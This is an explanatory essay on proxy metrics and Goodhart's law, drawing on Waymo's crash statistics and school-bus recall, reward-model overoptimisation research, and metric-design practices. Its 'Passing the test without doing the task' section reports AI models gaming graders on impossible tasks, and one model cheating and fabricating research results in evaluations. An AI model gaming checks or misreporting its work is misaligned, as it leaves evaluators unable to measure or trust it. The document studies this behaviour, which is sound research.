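A third death followed in Dallas in August 2026. Waymo's figures end before then and do not include Dallas. An SUV hit a pedestrian and threw him about 30 feet into the path of an empty Waymo car, which had slowed to about 5 mph. Alvarez (2026) reports in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* that the police blamed nobody.

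According to these accounts, the robotaxi did not start any of the three crashes. The crashes still belong in the comparison, because the human death rate includes deaths from crashes in which someone else hit a blameless driver.

At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about 3.3 deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. They would have had a 37 per cent chance of two or fewer, so Waymo's two deaths do not show that its cars have a lower death rate. With two deaths, the 95 per cent upper bound on that rate is about 6.3/n instead of 3/n, or 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, almost twice the human rate.

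To bring the bound down to 1.2, Waymo would need about 525 million miles with only two deaths, or about 650 million with three, the total once Dallas is included. Waymo reported in June that its cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. At 4 million a week, reaching 650 million would take almost two years from the end of June, and another death would increase the miles needed.

The figure of 1.2 is also only a rough benchmark for Waymo, because it includes freeways and country roads and counts people killed rather than vehicles in fatal crashes. Waymo has published more suitable benchmarks for fatal crashes but doesn't yet report a comparison, because it considers its mileage too low to detect a difference.

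Companies can use simulation to learn about deaths sooner. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler and simulated them with its software in place of one driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they depend on how well the simulator reproduces the road and the other driver's reactions.

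### Driving past stopped school buses

When a school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, other drivers generally have to stop too, because children may be crossing the road. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside such a bus, then drove around it. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the car passed in front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and then went down its other side past the stop arm.

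NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October 2025. It had only this one report, but Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, and the agency thought they had probably done the same thing before. The school district in Austin, Texas, then told NHTSA that it had recorded 19 incidents since the start of the school year. Government Technology quotes the district's description of a car that drove past a bus while a student "was still in the road".

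Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had programmed its cars to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. Afterwards, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of its way.

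Keeping out of a bus's way is usually good driving. Like the lane-keeping rewards that Knox and colleagues criticised, it is a proxy for a more important goal, and it does harm when it takes priority over that goal. The bus had stopped for its passengers, so moving out of its way achieved nothing and put the children at risk.

Crash counts were very unlikely to reveal this fault. The August release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix reached every car. At two million miles a week, that is about 18 million miles, over which Waymo's cars would normally average 0.2 serious crashes. If the release had tripled that average to 0.6, there would still have been about a 55 per cent chance of seeing none. Waymo's published figures also combine all its software releases, which makes a problem with any one release even harder to detect.

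None of the 19 incidents in Austin adds to Waymo's crash count, because no car hit anyone. A collision near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, in which a Waymo car struck a child and caused minor injuries, counts as one injury crash. NHTSA reported that the child had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV. A stopped bus with flashing lights is much easier to see, so we may learn more about the software from a car driving past one than from a collision that was hard to avoid.

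### Waymo's fix and the incidents that followed

Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October 2025. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed new software so that its cars would no longer prioritize clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. On 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. The filing lists 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions.

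The Austin district said that five of its 19 incidents happened after Waymo assured it that a software update would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. NHTSA had the district's letter by 24 November, so some of the five may have involved cars that had not yet received the update. But Education Week (2026) reported that the district had documented 23 incidents by late January and that they had continued after the December recall, and a delayed update cannot explain the incidents in the new year.

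An incident on 12 January 2026 shows how the behaviour could continue even if the fix worked as intended. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car in Austin that correctly stopped for a school bus on the other side of the road. The car then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person who helps the cars interpret unusual situations. The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

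The November update dealt with cars that moved off because they seemed to be blocking a bus. In this case, a human assistant gave the car the wrong answer. Preventing a repeat might require better training for assistants, a clearer view of the scene, or a rule that the car stays still whenever its own sensors detect a stop arm.

Six vehicles passed the bus that morning, and five of them had human drivers. Waymo considered how often people illegally pass stopped school buses before it decided on the recall, but its filing to NHTSA doesn't include a figure. A fair comparison between human drivers and Waymo's cars would divide each group's violations by the number of stopped buses it encountered.

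### The November 2026 query

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its original inquiry and opened a recall query, which examines whether an earlier recall solved the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, about three quarters of the fleet Waymo owns, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the agency's filing, which refers to "a large number of reported incidents". Most of the incidents identified in the original inquiry happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo said it had finished installing the fix.

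NHTSA will use the query to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency has not concluded that the fix failed, but it could ask for a new or wider recall after the query.

The word "majority" is also less informative than it seems, because the two periods differ in length. Suppose NHTSA had identified 100 incidents, 40 in the nine weeks before 17 November and 60 afterwards. The rate before the fix was then 4.4 a week. If the 60 were spread over the following 50 weeks, the rate fell to 1.2 a week, and the fix helped considerably. If they all happened by the middle of March, the rate was about 3.5 a week, slightly lower than before. NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, so outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth.

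Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" to how its cars behave around school buses and had "received no citations since March". Both this and NHTSA's statement can be true if most of the later incidents happened during the winter. In that case, the November fix wasn't enough, but later changes may have been enough.

However, citations are a weak proxy for what the cars do. A car gets one only if somebody records the violation and the authorities act on it. Austin's buses have cameras that film passing vehicles, but a car that passes a bus without a camera may leave no evidence outside Waymo's records. Schools also close for much of the summer, so the cars had few buses to pass for part of the period since March. In its filing, Waymo describes a car that slowed to 5 mph for a bus in September 2025 and then drove on before the stop arm had retracted. The company found this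 through its own monitoring, and nobody issued a citation.

Philip Koopman, the self-driving safety engineer who criticised disengagement reports, wrote in early 2026 that the recall had "failed to fully address the issue". In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months. Until then, the clearest fact about the fix is that Waymo installed it on all the affected cars. Replacing a worn brake part in every car usually ends the fault. But software can produce the same behaviour for several reasons, so counting updated cars shows that Waymo carried out the remedy, not that its cars no longer pass stopped school buses.

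A direct test would count how many stopped school buses the cars met and how many they passed illegally. By the same calculation as for deaths, if the cars meet n stopped buses and pass none illegally, the 95 per cent upper bound on the violation rate is 3/n. After 3,000 stopped buses without a violation, Waymo could claim a rate below one in 1,000. A fleet that met 1,000 stopped buses a week could collect this evidence in three weeks, whereas showing a lower death rate takes years.

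## Language models trained on a learned score: a measured case of Goodhart's law

Anyone watching can agree on whether a car passed a stopped school bus, but a chatbot's helpfulness is harder to settle because a person has to read the answer and judge it. Companies therefore train a second model to predict people's judgements and use its predictions as the score for training the chatbot.

The learned score is a computer program, so researchers can optimise against it as hard as they like and measure the result. Gao, Schulman and Hilton did this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) and found that the learned score kept rising, while the score it stood in for rose, peaked and then fell. More recent language models also sometimes pass an automatic check without doing the task. In one 2026 evaluation, this made the model's ability almost impossible to measure.

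### Why a chatbot learns from predicted ratings

OpenAI gives "How helpful is this response?" as an example of a question people can answer only by checking carefully. Training requires scores for far more answers than people could check, so developers collect a limited number of human judgements and use them to train a reward model, which then scores new answers automatically.

Raters usually see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A standard formula connects their choices to scores:

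probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of 2 points gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

### A large model in place of the raters

Finding the point where optimisation stops helping would require fresh human ratings at every stage, which is expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a "gold" reward model. It had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained language models on human feedback.

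The researchers used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the better one. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and checked the gold score, which the optimisation never used.

They optimised answers for the proxy's score in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers to a question and they keep the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model so that it is more likely to write answers the proxy scores highly.

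One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100 answers, one about a tornado had the highest proxy score, 0.90, but its gold score was −0.34. Scores for a single question fluctuate, and the smooth pattern appears only in averages over many questions.

### Measuring the optimisation pressure

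To compare different amounts of optimisation, Gao and colleagues measured how far the optimised answers had moved from the original model's. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum over all answers x of P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

Q(x) is the probability that the original model gives answer x, and P(x) is the probability after optimisation. The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. If optimisation changes nothing, every ratio is 1 and the KL divergence is 0. If it restricts the model to a group of answers that together came up one time in 16 originally, and keeps their relative frequencies the same, the KL divergence is log 16, or 2.77 nats.

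Best-of-16 is roughly the same as taking the top sixteenth of answers. It is slightly less selective, because sometimes none of the 16 answers belongs to that top group. The exact value is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, the KL divergence is 2.7726 − 0.9375, or about 1.84 nats. For n = 1,000, it is 6.908 − 0.999, or about 5.91 nats. Increasing the number of answers more than 60-fold only about triples the KL divergence.

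For small changes to a model, KL divergence grows with the square of the change. Gao and colleagues therefore measured distance by its square root, d, which is 1.35 for n = 16 and 2.43 for n = 1,000.

### Where the gold score peaks

Two formulas fitted the average gold score R, measured from the original model's score:

best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

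In the best-of-n formula, α is the gold score's initial rate of increase, and β sets how strongly further optimisation reduces it. The constants play similar roles in the reinforcement learning formula but have different values. That formula cannot be right very close to d = 0, where it gives an infinitely steep rise.

The gold score peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β × log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and its height is β times that distance.

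The table uses made-up values, α = 1 and β = 0.3, to show the shape of the best-of-n curve.

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 (peak) |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.16 |

With these values, generating 1,000 answers instead of 43 takes 23 times as much work and lowers the gold score by about a fifth. Stopping at 16 gives a gold score only 4 per cent below the peak. But a developer who sees only the proxy score can't see the decline, because the proxy score rises roughly in proportion to d and would be about 80 per cent higher at 1,000 answers than at 16.

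Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it at n = 60,000. It predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point for the same improvement. In tasks such as summarisation, OpenAI could typically train to a KL divergence of about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 answers per question to reach that divergence. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare the two methods. When the researchers plotted gold score against proxy score, the methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

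### Why the score falls

In the first section's example of 1,000 software versions, the winner's true quality was only half its score, but that quality kept rising as the search widened. Gao and colleagues attribute this kind of shortfall to α, and the eventual fall in true quality mainly to β. They think the fall happens because optimisation produces answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of failure extremal.

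They use answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may learn that length is good in itself. Optimisation then keeps making answers longer even after this stops improving them. The researchers had seen this in other experiments, where optimised models wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

### Larger proxies and more data

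Larger proxies led to higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, α barely changed with proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxies grew. In the best-of-n example, lowering β from 0.3 to 0.2 would raise the peak gold score from 0.83 to 1.25, and the peak would come at about 1,400 answers instead of 43.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did not.

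The researchers compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not over-optimise more. It gained less because its answers were better to begin with, but both models' gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The researchers also tried a common precaution, penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. This had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though they warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

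Another option is to collect new comparisons during training and retrain the proxy. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and α and β stay the same, adding up the rounds gives

R = d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

Retraining therefore adds β × d × log k to the gold score. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each further round adds less. Gao and colleagues derived this from their formula without testing it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes retraining as slowing over-optimisation with diminishing gains.

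Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of data, and a later study supplied one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that

gain in gold score ≈ constant × √(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. If K is the smaller of the two, more data does not help. If log M is smaller, more optimisation does not help and may do harm. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises log M from 9.2 to 13.8, so a hundred times as much data increases the possible gain by only about 22 per cent.

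### The gold standard was also a model

Of 30,000 answers to the riddle, the proxy scored one about a pothole highest. The gold model gave this answer 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it gave to "A sponge". Most people would probably prefer "A sponge", but this experiment treats the gold model's scores as the truth.

The gold model and the proxies also had the same basic design, so they may have shared mistakes that human raters would not make. Gao and colleagues mention this possibility and a larger problem that the experiment leaves out, which is that human raters can themselves choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. In an earlier experiment, a robotic hand trained on human ratings learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. The gold-model experiment measures the gap between a proxy and the ratings it learned from, but not the gap between the ratings and what people want.

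Later studies support the shape of the curves but share this limit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results of these methods too, with about half the error of a simple quadratic curve. But that study used GPT-4 as the judge, and Aouad and colleagues also used a model as their gold standard.

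### Thin-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

The fitted curves describe the fall in the gold score without proving what causes it. Theorists have asked whether the cause could be rare but very large errors in the proxy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy score as

U = V + X

where V is an answer's true value and X is the proxy's error. The errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Normally distributed errors, like those of the 1,000 software versions, have thin tails.

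Kwa and colleagues proved that optimisation keeps helping if the errors in the proxy score are thin-tailed and unrelated to the true value. As the developer relaxes the penalty on KL divergence from the original model, the true value can grow without limit if answers of unlimited value exist. If the errors are heavy-tailed, a model can have an extremely high proxy score and almost no KL divergence yet be no better than the original, which they call catastrophic Goodhart.

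Suppose the probability of an error larger than x is 1/x². One answer in a million then has an error above 1,000. If a model gives such answers 1 per cent of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average proxy score rises by at least 10 points. The KL divergence is only about 0.08 nats, and the true value does not change. If one answer in 100,000 instead has an error above a million, the average proxy score still rises by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of about 0.00015 nats.

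This strategy fails when errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1. An error above 1,000 is then so improbable that giving 1 per cent of answers such an error would require a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats. A limit on KL divergence therefore blocks the strategy when the errors have thin tails, but not when the tails are heavy.

The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training will find one. Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of texts. The scores mostly looked thin-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. A search for text with an extreme score found only text with a modest score, and using that text in 1 per cent of answers would take 13 nats and gain about 0.02 points.

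### When errors depend on quality

These findings seem to conflict with the fall in Gao's gold score. If the errors were thin-tailed and unrelated to quality, the gold score should have kept rising. Kwa and colleagues think the errors were related to quality, and that answers whose scores were much too high also tended to be worse. They acknowledge that the errors in OpenAI's reward models may instead have been heavy-tailed.

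Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, worked out what happens when the errors and the goal are related. If both are normally distributed, and a developer keeps only answers that score above a high threshold m, the average true value of those answers is approximately

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m

Here a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the error, and c is their covariance, which is negative if better answers tend to have lower errors. With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the fraction is one half, as in the example of the 1,000 versions. If the goal varies more than the error, the fraction is positive and the goal keeps improving. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this benign, even though the correlation between score and goal among the top answers shrinks towards zero.

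When the goal and the error are jointly normal, the expected goal is a straight-line function of the score, so it cannot rise and then fall as it does in Gao's curve. That shape requires errors that behave differently at high scores, which fits the explanation about unfamiliar answers.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also constructed a heavy-tailed example in which the worst answers have the largest errors. The goal averages 1 overall and cannot go below 0. Among answers that score above m, it averages approximately 1/m^(s − 1), where a larger s means a thinner tail. For m = 10, this average is about 0.01 when s = 3 and about 0.001 when s = 4.

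Here the thinner tail does more damage, which is the opposite of what happens when errors are unrelated to the goal. The example is artificial, but it shows that a developer deciding how far to optimise needs to know which answers get the large errors, as well as how thick the proxy's tails are.

### Passing the test without doing the task

Developers often train and test coding models with automatic checks, such as running a program to see whether it gives the right results. Passing these tests is only a proxy for working code, because they cover only some of the cases a program must handle. A model can write code that passes the tests but fails in other cases, or it can tamper with the check itself. Either way, it can score well without producing working code, much as the boat in CoastRunners collected points without finishing the race.

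Gao and colleagues did not expect their experiment to capture deliberate manipulation of the proxy, because their models were too weak for it. They warned that their formulas might no longer hold once models could manipulate it.

Researchers can measure this behaviour, called reward hacking or grader gaming, by setting tasks that cannot be done honestly, so any apparent success must come from gaming. *Reward Hacking* summarises results from the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published for its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

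| Model | Impossible coding tasks: no warning / told not to game | Impossible computer-use tasks: no warning / told not to game |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0 / 37.5% | 24.0 / 31.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5 / 20.0% | 13.3 / 3.8% |

The newer model gamed less often in every condition. Telling the models not to game reduced the rate in three of the four comparisons, but Opus 4.6 gamed more often in the computer-use tasks when told not to. These rates do not apply to ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists.

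Gaming can also spoil a model's evaluation. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software.

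eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. The higher figure is beyond the range where METR considers its test reliable. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but OpenAI's own system card, as quoted by R&D World, also reports "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

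OpenAI found much lower rates of misbehaviour in ordinary use. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol on real coding tasks from its employees and looked for a wider range of problems, including getting round restrictions and lying to users. The highest rate in its chart was 0.00251, or about one task in 400, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. This was still higher than the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.5. OpenAI reported that in a later simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

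*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that gaming should increase as reinforcement learning grows more powerful, because almost every reward has gaps and a stronger search finds more of them. The results for Sol fit this argument, but those for Mythos Preview and Astra show that a newer model can misbehave less. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites evidence that more capable systems often exploit faulty rewards more, but also cites one set of experiments in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion.

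Gao and colleagues could isolate the effect of optimisation because they kept the proxy fixed while optimising harder against it. A company releasing a new model may have changed its size, training and graders all at once. If the new model games its graders less, that may be because the graders improved faster than the model's ability to exploit them. It does not show that stronger optimisation against the same grader would be safe.

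## Design practices that keep a metric tied to its purpose

Developers cannot do without proxies, so they need ways to notice when a proxy has stopped tracking the goal and to limit the resulting harm. Eight practices help, though each has a drawback. Most of the evidence for them comes from cases where someone left one out. Waymo's release process includes several of them, as do the first global rules for automated driving, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026.

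Manheim sets out a general process for designing metrics. The designer works out how the system operates and whom it affects, identifies the goals, and decides which properties the metric most needs, such as low cost, speed or fairness. Then the designer lists possible metrics and what each would miss, plans how people will use them, and sets dates for reviewing them. The planning includes a "pre-mortem", in which everyone assumes the metric has failed and explains how. Manheim adds that the effort should match the stakes, since a minor metric may not be worth all this work.

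### Write down the goal before choosing a metric

Before choosing metrics, the team writes down what it wants in ordinary words and names everyone the car could hurt, including passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, people in other vehicles, and children getting off a bus. It then chooses metrics and records what each one leaves out. Without this document, managers tend to forget that a measure is an imperfect stand-in and start treating it as the goal, a mistake that management researchers call surrogation.

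It can be unclear who should be on the list. In May 2026, while experts were finishing the UN rules, one participant proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, some other participants asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects, and the group left the question for a later meeting.

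The document also has to say what to compare the car with. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes two standards. One requires a lower risk of injury and death than a modern car with a human driver, and the other requires a new system to be at least as good as existing ones. Suppose a new version of Waymo's software had twice as many injury crashes per mile as the current one. It would still have far fewer than human drivers, so it would meet the first standard but fail the second.

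*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that an earlier UN regulation and the EU's 2022 rules both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and take human driving as the baseline, but leave it unclear which kinds of harm count.

Agreeing on a goal takes time, and people may want incompatible things. A passenger in a hurry might want the car to overtake a cyclist, while the cyclist wants it to wait. Manheim thinks a compromise that nobody considers ideal is worth having, because a metric built on conflicting goals is often worse than no metric.

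### Check that the proxy predicts the goal, then optimise and check again

A developer can test a proxy by scoring varied versions of the system on both the proxy and a measure closer to the goal, then comparing the rankings. After optimising, the developer repeats the comparison with the new versions. A single check at the start would have missed the problem in Gao's experiment, where the gold score first rose with the proxy and then fell.

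Developers often check a proxy in stages, comparing displacement error with a simulator score and the simulator score with crashes. But correlations do not carry over from one stage to the next. Manheim's example is basketball: height helps and so does coordination, yet taller people tend to be less coordinated. If A and B have a correlation of r, and B and C have a correlation of s, then the correlation between A and C can lie anywhere in the range

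r × s ± √((1 − r²) × (1 − s²))

If displacement error has a correlation of 0.7 with the simulator score, and the simulator score has a correlation of 0.7 with crashes, the correlation between displacement error and crashes can be anywhere from −0.02 to 1. Displacement error could therefore be uncorrelated with crashes, even though it predicts the simulator score fairly well and the simulator score predicts crashes fairly well.

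Before any training, the team can do an easier check by trying to think of ways to score well while doing badly. Manheim calls this "pre-gaming." Knox's eight checks do this for reward functions, mostly with simple arithmetic. Manheim warns against answering each loophole with a detailed rule, because the rules may dictate the method and rule out better ones.

The full comparison takes a lot of work because it needs many versions, including some that drive badly, and a measure of driving quality that is slower to collect than the proxy. With only a few versions, the result is imprecise, as it was for the eight systems tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive.

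### Keep one measure that nobody trains on or is paid by

Before training starts, the company sets aside test scenarios and gives them to people who do not build the software and whose pay does not depend on the result. These people run the scenarios only on finished candidates and log each use.

The log matters because every use weakens the test. Suppose an unsafe version has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the engineers submit 20 such versions and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. Manheim recommends using a secret metric once and then changing it, as schools do with exam questions.

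Managers may also be tempted to reward a measure because it is informative. Manheim describes a British reading test that researchers developed to find six-year-olds who needed help. It soon became a way of grading teachers and schools.

Waymo separates some of the metrics it uses in development from its criteria for release. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes "hillclimbing" metrics, which engineers use to see whether a change improves the software. These appear in the release review for information only. But the formal criteria have their own targets, so engineers still have a reason to work towards those numbers.

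The main drawback is that engineers cannot learn from scenarios they are not allowed to see, which may include the dangerous ones that would most help them improve the car.

### Set floors for safety

When a metric averages safety and comfort, a gain in comfort can offset a loss of safety. To prevent this, the team decides which failures no other benefit can excuse, sets a minimum standard for each, and compares speed and comfort only among versions that meet every standard. The multiplied terms in NAVSIM's score work similarly within a single scene.

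An overall average can meet its minimum even when a small group is harmed, so each group needs its own minimum. Waymo's collision-avoidance tests, for example, set different minimum scores for different groups of scenarios, some involving other vehicles and others involving pedestrians or cyclists.

Floors also stop good releases. Suppose a company has 12 of them, and measurement error gives a good version a 5 per cent chance of failing each. If the errors are independent, 46 per cent of good versions will fail at least one. The company could loosen each floor until a good version fails it only 0.4 per cent of the time, but more bad versions will pass unless it collects more data.

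Perhaps for this reason, Waymo does not treat its criteria as automatic vetoes. Favarò and colleagues write that no criterion dominates the others and that one failing indicator seldom determines the decision, although single events have blocked entire deployments. A company could reserve automatic vetoes for a few failures that it can measure reliably and would be hard to excuse, such as passing a stopped school bus.

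People can also turn a limit into a target. Manheim cites a limit on airline crews' working hours, after which airlines began scheduling crews as close to the limit as they could. Similarly, a rule that cars must stay at least 1 metre from cyclists might produce cars that pass at exactly 1 metre, so the developer should keep measuring the distance even when every car meets the minimum.

### Test what the recordings leave out

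ChauffeurNet's bent trajectories exposed a weakness that ordinary recordings had hidden. To do this systematically, a developer lists the situations in which the car could hurt someone, compares the list with the recordings, and builds tests for whatever is missing. The list matters because a common way of estimating risk adds up the scenarios on it:

risk = sum over scenarios of (how often it occurs × chance of a crash × harm if it crashes)

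A scenario that nobody has listed adds nothing to this sum, so an incomplete list makes the car look safer than it is.

Waymo tracks how often it discovers new situations with a high potential for injury. A company can use such a record to estimate the chance that the next event will be of a new type. The statistician I. J. Good, developing an idea of Alan Turing's, showed that this chance is roughly the number of types seen exactly once divided by the total number of events. If a company has logged 2,000 near misses and 40 types have occurred only once, the next near miss has about a 2 per cent chance of being of a new type.

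Simulated tests are only as reliable as the simulator. If simulated cyclists never wobble, a car can pass every cycling test and still drive too close to real cyclists. Building realistic scenes and checking them against real traffic both take time.

### Limit how hard the system pushes the proxy

When a proxy score keeps rising after the true outcome has begun to fall, the simplest remedy is to stop training earlier. The developer sets a stopping rule in advance, such as ending training when a separate check has failed to improve three times in a row, and keeps the version that scored best on that check. The check must be different from the measure reserved for judging the final result, because using that measure every few hours to decide when to stop would make it a less reliable independent test.

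The same idea applies to people. Manheim suggests that salespeople who earn a bonus for reaching a target are less likely to steal credit from colleagues or annoy customers than those whose bonus keeps growing with sales. A robotaxi company could reward engineers for meeting a standard of comfort rather than for making the ride as smooth as possible.

Stopping early gives up any real improvement still to come, and a target can make people complacent. Manheim cites a carbon-credit scheme in which countries that had met their goals had no reason to attempt anything more ambitious.

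### Investigate single incidents

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) distinguishes the risk a system poses in a single scene from its average risk to society and argues that developers must consider both. A fleet can have a very low average risk and still handle one kind of scene badly, as Waymo's did when its cars passed stopped school buses.

For each incident, investigators ask what the worst plausible outcome would have been, search the logs for similar events, and count how often the car encountered the same situation. They then add the incident to the tests. Waymo rates bugs by their worst plausible severity, so a harmless event can still get urgent attention. Any risk that stays above "very low" after engineers have tried to reduce it becomes an "escalated issue" with a deadline.

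The count of open issues is also a proxy. A team under pressure could lower it by rating more risks "very low" or by closing issues before anyone has confirmed the fix. Incidents can mislead too, since a frightening video may draw engineers away from a less dramatic fault that injures more people, and a change that prevents one kind of crash may cause another. Investigators should use incidents to find faults and rates to decide how much each fault matters.

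### Set a date for revising or retiring each metric

Even a good metric can become misleading when conditions change. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) describes a fleet in San Francisco that began testing in areas where human drivers crashed less often than the county average. After its commercial launch, the fleet moved to busier streets, where the estimated human crash rate was over 30 per cent above the average. If the company had kept comparing its cars with the county average, they would probably have seemed to get worse even if the software had not changed.

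Teams can schedule reviews to check whether the metric still predicts the goal, whether anyone has found a way to game it, and whether a better one exists. Waymo introduces new criteria for information only, then adds them to its formal review once they have proved useful. California collected disengagement reports for more than a decade without scheduled reviews of the metric.

Changing a metric breaks the comparison with earlier years, and a company might do it just when its results get worse. Announcing review dates in advance and reporting both the old and new measures for a while makes this harder. Scanlon, Kusano and their co-authors, who work at Waymo, recommend publishing human benchmarks before the results and justifying the period each comparison covers.

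### How Waymo decides on a release

The process that Favarò and colleagues describe has twelve criteria.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, gaps in the design and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How an attacker could get in and what harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests for each written requirement |
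| Collision avoidance | Conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference such as a model of an attentive driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| Rules of the road | Obeying traffic law in test scenarios and in service |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
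| High severity | Situations that could cause serious injury |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each known bug |
| Risk management | Whether teams resolve escalated issues on time |
| Field safety | New hazards that appear in service |

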